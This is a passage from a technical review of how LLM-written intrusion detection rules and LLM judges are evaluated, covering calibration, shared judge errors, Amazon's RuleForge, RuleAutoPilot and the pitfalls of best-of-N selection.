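Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. For a simple average of $n$ equally reliable judges with error correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

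$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that number above 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

A different kind of judge may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two decision-making models, which are cheaper and faster than ordinary language models. Language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors that one of these models made. The results can't distinguish between shared training, overly literal reading and unclear instructions as the cause.

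Hossain and colleagues suggest labeling a small set of examples by a trusted method, then using it to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. For detection rules, the set would have to include rules that look right but fail, because several models might all approve those. RuleForge keeps the judge in the same model family but changes what it looks for by asking it fault-finding questions that experts helped write.

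### The methods compared

Most of the security evidence is about generated code. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) proposes testing conformal prediction, calibration models and abstention on vulnerability assessment and malware analysis, but has no results yet.

| Method | Labelled data needed | Effect on calibration and ranking | Tests on security tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Hundreds of past outputs with verdicts, from the same kind of task | Improves calibration; ranking stays the same or nearly so | Yes, vulnerability repair (Platt scaling) |
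| Local Platt scaling | The same, with enough examples for each cluster | Improves calibration; can change ranking | Yes, vulnerability repair |
| Execution gating | None, but needs functional tests | Lowers ECE, possibly only by changing the mix; ranking not measured | Yes, generated code |
| Repair guided by confidence | Past outputs with verdicts, to set the filter | Made calibration worse; ranking not measured | Yes, generated code |
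| Agreement across samples | None | Can improve ranking; fails on consistent mistakes | Only a version calculated from the test results |
| Conformal prediction and abstention | Labelled examples from the same conditions as the intended use | Limits the error rate; improves neither | None found |
| Training on a scoring rule | Thousands of tasks with automatic grading | Improves both on familiar tasks, less on new ones | None found |
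| Judge from another model family | A small trusted set, to measure shared errors | Uncertain for both | None found |

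## Tests of the detection rules that models write

Anyone who wants to check a model's confidence needs a verdict on each rule from something other than the model. When a study says that a rule "works", it can mean any of four things:

1. The rule parses, so the detection engine loads it without an error.
2. It matches the attack described in the prompt.
3. It stays quiet on harmless data.
4. It works in a real deployment, where it fires on real attacks and the engineers can cope with its false alarms.

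The Jira rule with "or" in place of "and" would parse and match the attack, but it would also flag ordinary visitors. Most published tests stop well short of deployment, and some never run the rules on any data.

### Rules that parse but may not work

In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), up to 90% of the network rules written by large models parsed, but intrusion detection specialists judged only 37.5% correct and fit for use. The rules were often too general, relied too much on plain text matching or contained faulty logic. The 37.5% figure is rough because 14 of the 137 people invited had responded by the first deadline. It also reflects the specialists' opinions of how the rules would behave.

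*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSigma, which turns threat reports into Sigma rules. It splits the attack in a report into steps, adds facts from public databases, and looks up similar rules in the public Sigma collection to use as templates. One model then adapts the template into a draft rule, and a second model, the validator, scores the draft and sends back criticism until the score is high enough.

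The researchers tested AutoSigma on 20 blog posts about attacks on cloud services, for which human-written rules exist. They compared it with an earlier system, LLMCloudHunter:

| Average per post | AutoSigma with GPT-4o-mini | AutoSigma with a small local model | LLMCloudHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written | 21 | 25 | 8 |
| Rules that convert to a SIEM query | 100% | 78% | 94% |
| Human rules with an equivalent | 83% | 75% | 74% |
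| Rules with no human counterpart | 12 | 11 | 2 |

(The paper defines the third measure as a number of generated rules, but 83% makes sense only as a share of the human rules, because 12 of the 21 generated rules had no counterpart.)

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count those 12 rules as discoveries because they correspond to behaviour in the posts. The rules may be useful, but a rule that matched the posts and also flagged half the company would count as a discovery too. The measures compare rules with reports and with other rules, not with logs. The relevance score, for example, is the similarity in meaning between a report's text and that of its rules, so swapping "and" for "or" in a rule would hardly change the score.

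The validator helped with syntax. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of valid rules rose from 85% to 100% on five reports about one attacker group. With the small local model, it rose from 47.5% to 71.7% across reports on three groups. But a parser finds syntax errors more reliably than a language model does, and it uses almost no computation.

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues warn that their validator model is not designed to handle hallucinations. They rely on low temperatures and fine-tuned models instead, but even at a low temperature a model can repeat an invented log field every time. The scoring wouldn't reveal invented content either. AutoSigma's rules refer to many attack techniques that the reports never mention, and the researchers count these as enrichment. Some are probably sensible inferences from the databases, but the count includes any that the model made up. The count is also uncertain,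 because the text reports 91 new techniques while the table adds up to 39 with Llama and 37 with GPT-4o-mini.

In one or two cases, the two models never settled on a rule and the loop kept running. The researchers then limited it to five rounds. The validator still finds a fault in any rule that reaches the limit, so a reviewer would want to know which rules these are.

### Scores from a model judge

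In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 3,635 public Sigma rules, so that analysts could run the models on networks with no outside connection. They kept all examples made from the same rule in the same data split, so no test rule appeared in training, although close variants might have. For each of the 188 test rules, another model, gpt-oss:20b, compared the output with the original rule and scored it from 0 to 10. Syntax was scored separately and automatically.

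| Model | Syntax | Detection logic | Selectivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-Hunter (Mistral 7B) | 9.29 | 8.04 | 7.95 | 8.17 |
| Sigma-Hunter (Phi-4) | 8.17 | 8.01 | 7.90 | 8.03 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 9.08 | 7.83 | 7.45 | 7.88 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 6.98 | 6.96 | 7.36 |
| Mistral 7B without fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.56 | 4.17 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.83 |

Llama 4 and gpt-oss:20b had almost the same syntax score, but the judge scored gpt-oss:20b's detection logic higher. One test rule detects the program curl.exe with "file:///" in its command, a way of reading local files. Sigma-Hunter's rule included both conditions. The rule from gpt-oss:20b had only "file:///", so it would also match any other program with that text in its command. Both rules got full marks for syntax and choice of fields, but for selectivity the judge gave Sigma-Hunter's rule 10 and gpt-oss:20b's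 rule 4.

The overall scores are hard to interpret. Qwen3 4B almost never produced a rule that the researchers could extract, yet it still averaged 3.83. The judge was also one of the models being tested. It ranked itself below both fine-tuned models, so self-preference can't explain their lead, but a judge that rewards closeness to a public Sigma rule will tend to favour models trained on the public Sigma collection. The prompts also included the log source, the field names, some of the values and the condition that joins them, so much of the rule's design was already done.

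Davaslioglu and Kompella don't claim that the rules are ready to use. The analyst has to check the fields against local logs, run the rule on historical data, adjust its filters and put it through review. The benchmark includes none of these steps, which would show whether the rule raises false alarms and whether it works in the organisation's own systems.

A high accuracy figure can also come from human ratings. *FALCON* (Mitra, Bazarov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes network and file rules from threat intelligence, with a reported accuracy of 95%. Its summary gives accuracy together with inter-rater agreement, a measure of how often people who rate the same item agree. The 95% therefore appears to depend at least partly on people's judgments of the rules, and shouldn't be read as the share of attacks the rules would catch.

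### Rules run on attacks and harmless data

Running a rule gives a more conclusive result, but that result depends on which data the researchers use. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) reports that its rules detected 81.5% of attacks on internet-connected devices and raised no alarms on harmless traffic. The test used the same attacks that the system had used to write the rules. The system produced no rule for the other 18.5%, so every attack that had a rule was detected. This is little evidence that the rules would detect new variants of those attacks.

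Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) report the most thorough test in *RuleAutoPilot*. Their system starts with recorded network traffic from malware running in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. It filters out routine background traffic and has a language model write Suricata rules for what remains. It then loads each rule and replays both the malware traffic and harmless traffic. The system sends a failing rule back for up to three repairs and drops it if it still fails.

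The researchers ran the system with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on 1,296 recordings from 192 malware families. For the correct answer they used Emerging Threats Open (ET Open), a public collection of expert-written rules. Each generated rule should raise alerts on the same connections as the ET Open rules do. They score the agreement with F1, which combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}.$$

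These are the results as they added the checks one by one:

| Checks | F1 against expert rules | Parse | Fire on the malware | False alarms on harmless recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 81.8% | 72.1% | 0.091% |
| Syntax | 0.456 | 85.2% | 71.5% | 0.091% |
| Syntax and malware | 0.537 | 85.2% | 80.9% | 0.128% |
| All three | 0.539 | 85.3% | 81.1% | 0.006% |

Replaying the malware produced the largest improvement in F1, the measure of agreement with the expert rules. It also increased false alarms by about 40%, probably because a rule loosened enough to fire on the malware also matches more harmless activity. Replaying harmless activity removed those false alarms but hardly changed F1, so a team that watched only F1 might have left out the harmless replay.

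The rates for parsing and firing seem to count a recording with no rule as a failure. For recordings with at least one remaining rule, the rules fired on the malware 95% of the time.

The false-alarm rate of 0.006% is very low, but it was measured per recording, and each recording covers one harmless program in a sandbox. A company network carries the traffic of many people and programs at once, so the rate can't be converted into false alerts per day.

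Rehman and colleagues also gave the system 191 recordings that contained only harmless traffic, to see whether it would still write rules. The filter removed 126 completely. The model wrote a rule for only one of the remaining 65, flagging an outdated version of an encryption protocol. It did much better than the models that Kalai and colleagues tested on factual questions, which answered far too often. One reason may be that the system lets the model treat traffic as background and write nothing.

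In a comparison on 200 malware recordings, the system with gpt-oss-120b produced no rules for 42 of them. Its average precision was 0.66 on the recordings where it produced rules, and 0.52 across all 200 if the other 42 count as zero.

The same comparison shows that rules can have a moderate average precision even when most of their alerts don't match an expert's. Claude Opus 5, working in the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, had an average precision of 0.54 and a sensitivity of 0.97. But its rules raised alerts on 11 times as many connections as the expert rules did, so at most one in eleven of its alerts could match an expert's, a precision of about 0.09 over all recordings combined. The average is higher because it gives every recording equal weight, and a few recordings probably produced most of the alerts. Inside RuleAutoPilot, the same model had an average precision of 0.62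 and a sensitivity of 0.83, with 1.5 times as many alerts as the expert rules.

A rule could pass all these checks by matching details specific to one recording. The researchers therefore tried the generated rules on other malware from the same family, where they fired 58% of the time, compared with 55% for the expert rules. The generated rules were less precise, however. F1 fell from 0.61 on mostly unencrypted recordings to 0.36 on mostly encrypted ones. The tests did not cover attackers who study the rules and change their traffic to avoid them.

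*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark, gives an agent written threat reports, which engineers also often start from. The agent explores logs with queries, then writes a Sigma rule and an executable query. The logs cover one to three days and mix ordinary activity with attacks that the researchers carried out on Linux machines and cloud systems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations on 50 tasks, with 0.637 out of 1.

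That does not mean that 64% of its rules worked, because up to 0.35 of the score rewards intermediate steps, such as finding the right report or running at least two successful queries. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 0.372 of the 0.65 available for the finished detection, or 57%. That part of the score combines the query's F1 with an assessment of the Sigma rule by another model, GPT-5-Mini. Agents could also test their queries on the attack logs before submitting. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 models sometimes overthink, because medium reasoning effort beat high effort in all three generations. But the differences were at most 0.02, less than the standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

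### Tests designed by a rule vendor

F1 measures each rule on its own. A security team usually adds a new rule to thousands of others, and a precise rule is worth little if the existing ones already catch everything it does. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) account for this overlap in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*. They work at Sublime Security, an email security company, and illustrate their method with rules written by the company's detection team and by its Automated Detection Engineer (ADÉ), an agent that writes rules for email.

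The method comes from supervised learning, where researchers keep some examples out of training and use them for the test. Here, the human-written rules provide the comparison. Bertiger and colleagues measure three properties:

- Detection accuracy blends a rule's precision with its unique true positives, the attacks that it adds to what other rules catch.
- The cost of syntactic correctness is what the company pays to get a rule that parses. If an attempt costs 10 cents and half the attempts parse, a usable draft costs 20 cents on average.
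- Robustness concerns how well the rule's logic holds up when an attacker changes details.

The measures are sensible. Sublime Security's *More than plausible nonsense* (2025) points out that an agent's rule can be syntactically perfect and still be illogical, easy to bypass or noisy. But the company built both the agent and the test, so an independent group would need to repeat the comparison before buyers could rely on it. The framework is open source, which makes that possible.

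### How far the tests go

The studies with figures reach these levels:

| Study | Parses | Matches the attack | Quiet on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Syntax* | Up to 90% | 37.5% correct and deployable, in experts' opinion | Covered by the same opinion |
| Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues | 100% with the cloud-based models | Compared only with reports and human rules | No figure |
| Davaslioglu and Kompella | 9.29 out of 10 | 8.04 out of 10 from a model judge | 7.95 out of 10 from a model judge |
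| *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* | Checked by running the rules | 81.5%, on the attacks used to write them | No false alarms |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Checked by running the queries | Part of a mixed score, best result 57% | Part of the same score |
| Rehman and colleagues | 85.3% | 81.1% | False alarms on 0.006% of recordings |

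None of these figures comes from rules in daily use. *ACE* (2026), a system that turns intrusion alerts into new Suricata rules, processed eight alerts and produced six rules from three of them. Its reported deployment success of 100% means that all six rules reached the machine that runs the detection software, but it doesn't show that they caught anything there. RuleForge comes closer to a real deployment test because Amazon validates the rules against production traffic.

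The results also don't include the model's confidence in each rule. AutoSigma's validator scores every draft, but the system uses the score only to decide when to stop. Rehman and colleagues could test calibration with little extra work, since they have a verdict on each of 2,530 rules. About 83% passed all three checks without repair, so a model that gave every rule a 0.83 chance of passing would be calibrated. If rules were instead judged by how closely they matched an expert's, 0.83 would probably be far too high.

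People who write rules also state their confidence. Rehman and colleagues, for example, print an ET Open rule labeled "confidence High". None of the studies above measures how often such labels are right.

### How good human rules are

Human rules are also far from perfect, and assuming otherwise makes generated rules look worse. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) had 60 people, most of them master's students in cybersecurity, write Suricata rules for recorded attacks in two-hour workshops. Three experienced engineers from a commercial security team did the same exercise. Everyone could test their rules on a few visible recordings. The researchers then ran the rules on hidden recordings, which had newer or disguised versions of the attack and different harmless traffic.

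The participants' rules had an average precision of 0.84 and caught 59% of the attacks. The experts' rules caught 65%, but three people are too few for a firm comparison. About a third of the participants' submissions didn't load. Two public ET rules caught 67% of the attacks in one scenario, and another public rule caught 25% in a scenario about malicious downloads.

One task was to detect when a web server reveals its settings through a PHP function called phpinfo. A natural rule matches "/phpinfo." in the request, but it flags failed attempts and misses pages with a different name, so its F1 was 0.56. A rule that matches the phpinfo page in the server's response scored 1.0. Both could pass the visible tests. After participants passed those tests, further editing didn't consistently improve their scores on the hidden tests and sometimes lowered them. Teuwen and colleagues conclude that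 rule writers need more labelled data. A model that checks its drafts against a single recording also has too little labelled data.

Rules also fail after release. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* reports that Conifers, a security company, assessed 14,652 detections among its own customers. In the average organisation, 47% needed attention. Some had logic errors, such as conditions that could never be true. Others searched the wrong table, or relied on data that had stopped arriving or changed format. The rest duplicated other rules or were so noisy that analysts ignored them. All of them still appeared as deployed on the customers' dashboards.

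Conifers has an interest in a high number, since it argues that AI should close these gaps. "Needs attention" is also broader than "broken", because a duplicate rule may work well. The figure covers detections managed by vendors as well as those written by customers. Even so, the assessment makes it hard to assume that a rule is correct just because an organisation runs it. If the data a rule relies on can change, a verdict from the day of release can become outdated, and so can any confidence figure calibrated against it.

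### What agreement with human rules can prove

Several of these tests score a generated rule by its similarity to a human one, which can rank a much better rule far below a copy of the human one. Suppose an expert's rule catches 25 of 100 versions of an attack and raises no false alarms, much like the weakest public rule in the workshops. An exact copy gets an F1 of 1 even though it misses 75 versions. A generated rule that catches all 100, also without false alarms, has a precision of 0.25 against the expert's rule because the other 75 alerts count as mistakes, so its F1 is only 0.4.

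Rehman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They count a false positive against a rule that recognises malware by a different but equally valid sign, and no rule can score higher than the expert's. Their F1 of 0.54 may therefore underestimate how good the rules are.

Faults that a model shares with the expert rules can instead raise its score. If the experts who write rules for a public collection tend to overlook encoded copies of a text, a model trained on that collection may omit them too, and the comparison will show perfect agreement. This matters most for Sigma-Hunter, which learned from the collection that supplied its test. Rehman and colleagues looked for signs of memorised rules by separating out the 1,116 malware recordings that were newer than gpt-oss-120b's training data. F1 on those recordings was nearly the same, at 0.533. That is reassuring, but more than half of the 480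 expert rules that fired on them were older than the training cutoff, so the model could have been trained on those rules.

Agreement is still useful evidence that a model can write roughly what a competent engineer would, but it doesn't show that either of them is right. Cases where one rule fires and the other doesn't are more informative, because someone can look at the traffic and decide which rule was wrong. Rehman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether agreement with a public collection correlates with good detection in practice, and that finding out would require alerts from a live deployment.

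## RuleForge: a report from a deployed rule generator at Amazon

Amazon runs RuleForge in production, and Garg and colleagues checked its rules against real traffic. They also measured how well a model's confidence in a rule predicted the result of that check, which AutoSigma and RuleAutoPilot did not do. The model's rating of its own rules was useless as a predictor, but a model judge did noticeably better when the prompt asked about specific faults. But the evidence for the judge is thin, mainly because the traffic check can't detect missed attacks.

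### From a CVE to a deployed rule

Before RuleForge, as Amazon explains in a later article about the system, an analyst looked for public code that exploits a vulnerability, studied the attack, wrote a rule and ran queries on traffic logs to see how accurate it was. After some tuning, another engineer reviewed the rule. RuleForge automates everything before that review. For CVE-2023-26256, the path traversal flaw in the Jira add-on, the process would look like this:

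1. RuleForge collects public exploit code and scores it, using its content and threat intelligence, to decide which vulnerabilities to cover first. It works from a Nuclei template, a structured file for a vulnerability scanner of that name, which contains a short description and examples of malicious requests. Only a small fraction of known vulnerabilities have one.
2. A language model drafts five candidate rules in parallel, with different configurations. One might look for "../../" in the query string and another for the fileName parameter.
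3. RuleForge runs each candidate on ten synthetic requests, seven of them attacks and three harmless.
4. A model judge reads the vulnerability description and the rule, and estimates how likely the rule is to have certain faults.
5. RuleForge runs the rule on logs of real traffic and looks up the reputation of the internet (IP) addresses that sent the matching requests.
6. A security engineer examines the rule in Amazon's ordinary code review system and decides whether to accept it.

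When a candidate fails an automated check, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times per candidate and 25 times per CVE. Garg and colleagues place the synthetic tests before the judge, while Amazon places them after it.

The synthetic tests are a weak filter for false positives, because a rule that flags two of the three harmless requests can still pass. Suppose a rule flags half of all harmless requests. If the three test requests were a random sample, the rule would flag at most two of them 87.5% of the time ($1 - 0.5^3$). A rule that flags 0.1% of harmless requests, which was enough to make eleven out of twelve alerts false in the invented busy-website case, would almost never flag any of the three. The tests can catch a rule that fails to match the attack at all, but the later steps have to find nearly all the rules that are too broad.

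### The model's rating of its own rules

Garg and colleagues first had the model state its confidence in each rule while writing it, which gave the values between 0.7 and 0.9 mentioned earlier. They found that these values were no real help in telling good rules from bad ones.

A team that accepted everything at or above 0.7 would accept every rule, and a higher threshold would split the rules more or less at random.

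Amazon says the solution was to separate writing rules from judging them. The wording of the questions also had to change, because a judge was still poorly calibrated when asked a generic question about its confidence in the rule.

### Two questions about faults

The judge's prompts avoid the ambiguous word "correct". One prompt asks for the probability that the rule misses malicious requests of the kind in the CVE description. The other asks for the probability that the rule targets something that merely correlates with the vulnerability.

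Suppose everyone who attacks a certain flaw uses the same published script, which sends the name "python-requests" with each request. That name is a correlate of the attack. A rule that looks for it would catch all the known attacks, but it would also flag every harmless program that uses the same Python library, and an attacker could avoid the rule by changing the name.

The question about correlates partly makes up for the judge's lack of harmless traffic to test against. The judge can check the rule against the description to see whether it depends on something an attack doesn't need. This doesn't catch every false alarm, since a rule can target the right mechanism and still match an unusual but legitimate request.

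RuleForge subtracts each probability from one to get a sensitivity score and a specificity score, then multiplies them:

$$\text{confidence} = (1 - p_{\text{miss}})\,(1 - p_{\text{correlate}}).$$

A sensitivity score below 0.5 or a specificity score below 0.7 sends the judge's written reasoning back to the rule-writing model as feedback. Here are four invented rules:

| Rule | Probability of missing attacks | Probability of targeting a correlate | Sensitivity score | Specificity score | Confidence | Result |
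|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | Passes |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | Just passes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Needs refinement |
| D | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | Needs refinement |

Rule C has a much higher overall confidence than rule B, yet C fails and B passes, because the thresholds apply to the separate scores. The threshold is stricter for specificity, which fits because Garg and colleagues prioritize avoiding false positives. The names of the scores are a little misleading. A sensitivity score of 0.7 means that the judge estimates a 70% chance that the rule doesn't have the fault this score covers, not that the rule catches 70% of attacks.

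The product equals the probability that a rule has neither fault only if the two faults are independent. For rule A, that gives 0.56. The probability would be 0.70 if the faults overlapped as much as possible and 0.50 if they never occurred together. The faults could be dependent in either direction. A rule that targets a correlate can have both, like the "python-requests" rule, but broadening a rule tends to reduce missed attacks and increase false alarms. The product may still rank rules well, but it needs a calibration test before anyone reads 0.56 as a 56% chance.

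The written reasoning from RuleForge's judge is probably as valuable as the score, because it can identify a specific fault, such as a pattern that matches every query parameter containing a single quote. In the repair loop built by Siddiq and colleagues, the model received its program back with a general instruction to fix the vulnerabilities, and it usually failed.

### The judge's results

On 100 rules, the judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17. Its AUROC was 0.75, which means it would rank a good rule above a bad one about three times out of four.

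Both figures are quite uncertain because they come from only 100 rules. If half of the rules were good, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.85, and a less even split would make the interval wider. The judge was therefore better than chance, but could be mediocre or fairly good. The small sample also inflates the ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated judge whose scores were spread evenly over ten bins would get an ECE of about 0.10, because the share of good rules in each bin of ten would vary by chance.

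Garg and colleagues also compared different wordings of the question. Asking about problems with the rule gave a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than asking whether the rule was right. Questions written in consultation with security experts did better than generic ones. Even the generic questions about false positives and false negatives had a worse AUROC than the expert versions, so splitting the judgement into two parts doesn't explain the whole improvement. The useful part seems to be the experts' knowledge of how rules fail.

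If Garg and colleagues used the same 100 rules to choose the prompt's wording and to measure its performance, the 0.75 is probably a little too high, because the best of several prompts on a small test usually scores best partly by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on a new set of rules would show how large the overestimate is.

The figures Amazon quotes most often come from a trial on 50 CVEs. Compared with synthetic tests alone, adding the judge reduced false positives by 67% and the number of rules that matched no traffic by 71%. Amazon says the number of true positives stayed the same. Garg and colleagues present the same two percentages in their conclusion as reductions since the judge went into production on 1 August 2025, so it is unclear whether they also hold for the rules written since then. The sample is also small. If the trial counted one rule per CVE, a fall from 9 false positives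 to 3 would be a 67% reduction.

The unchanged number of true positives is surprising for a judge with an AUROC of 0.75. If good and bad rules both had bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, a filter that removed two thirds of the bad rules would also remove about 30% of the good ones. The refinements may have made up for this loss, since a rejected candidate gets another attempt. In that case, the 67% would reflect the combined effect of the judge and the refinements, and a team that used such a judge only as a filter would probably lose more good rules.

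### Correctness inferred from IP addresses

The results above depend on how Garg and colleagues judged whether a rule was good. They used the reputation of the IP addresses whose requests the rule matched. A rule was probably right if it matched addresses known for attacks, and a likely source of false positives if it matched apparently ordinary ones. This method takes little work and uses real traffic instead of another model's assessment.

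However, checking address reputation reveals little about missed attacks, because the check covers only the requests that a rule matched. If the Jira rule caught every plain attack and missed every percent-encoded one, all of its matches would still come from malicious addresses, and the rule would look perfect. The traffic data therefore barely tests half of what the judge estimates, the chance that a rule misses attacks. The exception is a rule that matches nothing, which may be missing attacks, but the logs may also contain no attack on that vulnerability.

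The check can also approve a rule that matches the wrong attacks. The version of the Jira rule with "or" in place of "and" would flag path traversal attempts against any software. Most of those attempts would probably come from addresses with a bad reputation, so the rule could pass without identifying the vulnerability it was written to detect. The check could also reject a correct rule, because an attacker with a new address may have no reputation yet, and many people can share one address.

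The kind of traffic also makes a large difference. Amazon says it applies its rules to data such as requests to MadPot and likely exploit attempts flagged by Sonaris, an internal detection system. MadPot is a network of honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. Ordinary customers have little reason to visit a honeypot, so almost any rule that matches something there will match a hostile sender.

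The invented rule that catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless requests has a precision of 8% on a site where one request in 10,000 is an attack, and 99.9% on data where half the requests are attacks. This isn't a fault in RuleForge if Amazon uses its rules mainly on traffic where attacks are that common, but another company can't use its results to estimate how many false alarms the rules would raise on an ordinary web server.

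Garg and colleagues also compared the judge's written reasoning with that of human experts on nine rules, a test that doesn't depend on IP addresses. The judge agreed with the experts on six rules and was too confident on the other three. Amazon reports the six agreements but doesn't mention the overconfidence. With only nine rules, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 88%. It is still a concern that all three errors were overconfident, because overconfidence lets bad rules through.

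It is also unclear how independent the judge is. Amazon calls it a separate, dedicated model, but Garg and colleagues used models from the Claude family for both writing and judging. A separate request prevents the model from rating a rule while still writing it, but it doesn't prevent self-preference or give the judge any knowledge that the writing model lacked. If neither model accounts for percent-encoding, the judge will approve a rule that fails to handle it.

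### Fault-finding prompts in other models

Garg and colleagues recommend that evaluation prompts tell the model to act as a critic and look for flaws. Amazon says this is because language models tend towards affirmation. If so, a model asked "Is this rule right?" will approve too many rules, while a model asked "What is wrong with it?" will be more cautious because it tends to accept the suggestion that the rule has flaws.

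Whether this works may depend on the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, gave 14 language models acting as judges pairs of opposite questions about the same text, such as whether it was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge would answer yes to one and no to the other. None was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself least, in 5.7% of cases on average, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 7.9%. Two of the smallest models did so more than half the time.

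The Llama models tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, while the GPT models tended to reject it. A judge that tends to say no would report fewer faults when asked about them, and so give higher confidence in the rule, the opposite of what Amazon wants. These tendencies were small, at most 2.4 percentage points for any Llama or GPT model, and the questions required a yes or no instead of a probability. Hwang and colleagues tested no Claude models and no security tasks. Their results don't contradict those of Garg and colleagues, but they are a good reason for a team with a different model to compare both wordings on its own rules.

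A tendency to agree can't fully explain Amazon's result either. If the negative wording had only lowered the judge's confidence in every rule by a similar amount, its calibration could have improved, but its ranking of the rules would have stayed about the same. Garg and colleagues found that AUROC, which measures ranking, improved as well. Perhaps searching for faults leads the model to consider specific ways the rule could fail, and so to identify real ones.

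### Choosing from several candidates

RuleForge drafts five candidate rules to raise the chance that at least one is good. Garg and colleagues report that this consistently works better than drafting a single candidate. But each additional candidate also adds a chance that a bad rule will get past the judge.

Suppose all five candidates for a CVE are bad and the judge wrongly accepts a bad rule 20% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one bad rule passes is

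$$1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67.$$

If all five candidates are bad, a judge that correctly rejects 80% of bad rules will approve at least one of them about two thirds of the time. All five are quite likely to be bad when no web rule can detect the vulnerability, which was the most common reason for rejecting rules in Amazon's experiment with prose descriptions. RuleForge should produce nothing in these cases, and extra candidates make that less likely.

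Most CVEs will have a mixture of good and bad candidates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this situation. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are good, $\tau$ the probability that the judge accepts a good draft and $\phi$ the probability that it accepts a bad one. Each draft then has a probability $a = \tau p$ of being good and accepted, and $b = \phi(1-p)$ of being bad and accepted. If the system picks at random among the accepted drafts, the probability of ending up with a good rule after $N$ drafts is

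$$\frac{a}{a+b}\,\bigl(1-(1-a-b)^N\bigr).$$

The part in large brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one draft, and it approaches one as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted drafts that are good. It doesn't depend on $N$, so generating more drafts can't raise the chance of success above it.

A hypothetical set of 100 CVEs illustrates the effect on RuleForge. For 80 of them, 40% of drafts are good. For the other 20, no good rule exists. The judge accepts 80% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones.

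| Drafts per CVE | Good rules chosen | Bad rules, 80 workable CVEs | Bad rules, 20 unworkable CVEs | Bad share of all chosen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 10 | 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 55 | 21 | 13 | 38% |
| 25 | 58 | 22 | 20 | 42% |

Going from one draft to five more than doubles the number of good rules but also adds about 20 bad ones. Going from 5 to 25 adds only 3 good rules and nearly 8 bad ones, because almost all the workable CVEs already have a rule by then. RuleForge's refinements aren't independent drafts, since each one responds to a specific criticism, so they should do better than the results in the last row. The traffic check and the human reviewer may still remove the bad rules.

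Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a much more thorough one. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and programs that passed on those tasks were more often wrong. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computing. If that penalty exceeded the benefit of a right program, the best number for a weak model could be zero. For detection rules, the harm from accepting a bad rule includes the reviewer's wasted time and, if the reviewer misses the fault, false alarms or missed attacks.

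The 67% assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which isn't true of real judges. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, got past at least six of eight judges. Five drafts from the same model may also share a flaw. If the judge either accepts all five bad drafts or rejects all five, the probability that a bad rule passes stays at 20%. The true figure for this example is probably between 20% and 67%. A lower figure due to shared mistakes isn't reassuring, though, because five near-identical drafts also add little to the chance of finding a good one.

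#### Ranking candidates for the same CVE

RuleForge uses its checks to select the best-performing rule rather than picking one at random. If the judge's scores influence that choice, the judge has to rank different rules for the same CVE. An AUROC calculated over rules for many CVEs doesn't directly measure how well it does this. For example, an easy CVE might have five good rules, all with a confidence of 0.9, while a hard one has four bad rules and one good one, all with a confidence of 0.6. The AUROC would be 0.92 because most good rules score higher than the bad ones, but the scores wouldn't help find the one good rule for the hard CVE.

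The difference can be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Compared with choosing at random, picking the response with the highest score gave only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

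The drop was much smaller on software tasks. Iyengar reports that one verifier of program patches had an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks and 0.75 within tasks. Detection rules are closer to patches than to chatbot responses, so the smaller drop may be the better estimate for RuleForge, but only an AUROC calculated within each CVE would show the actual drop.

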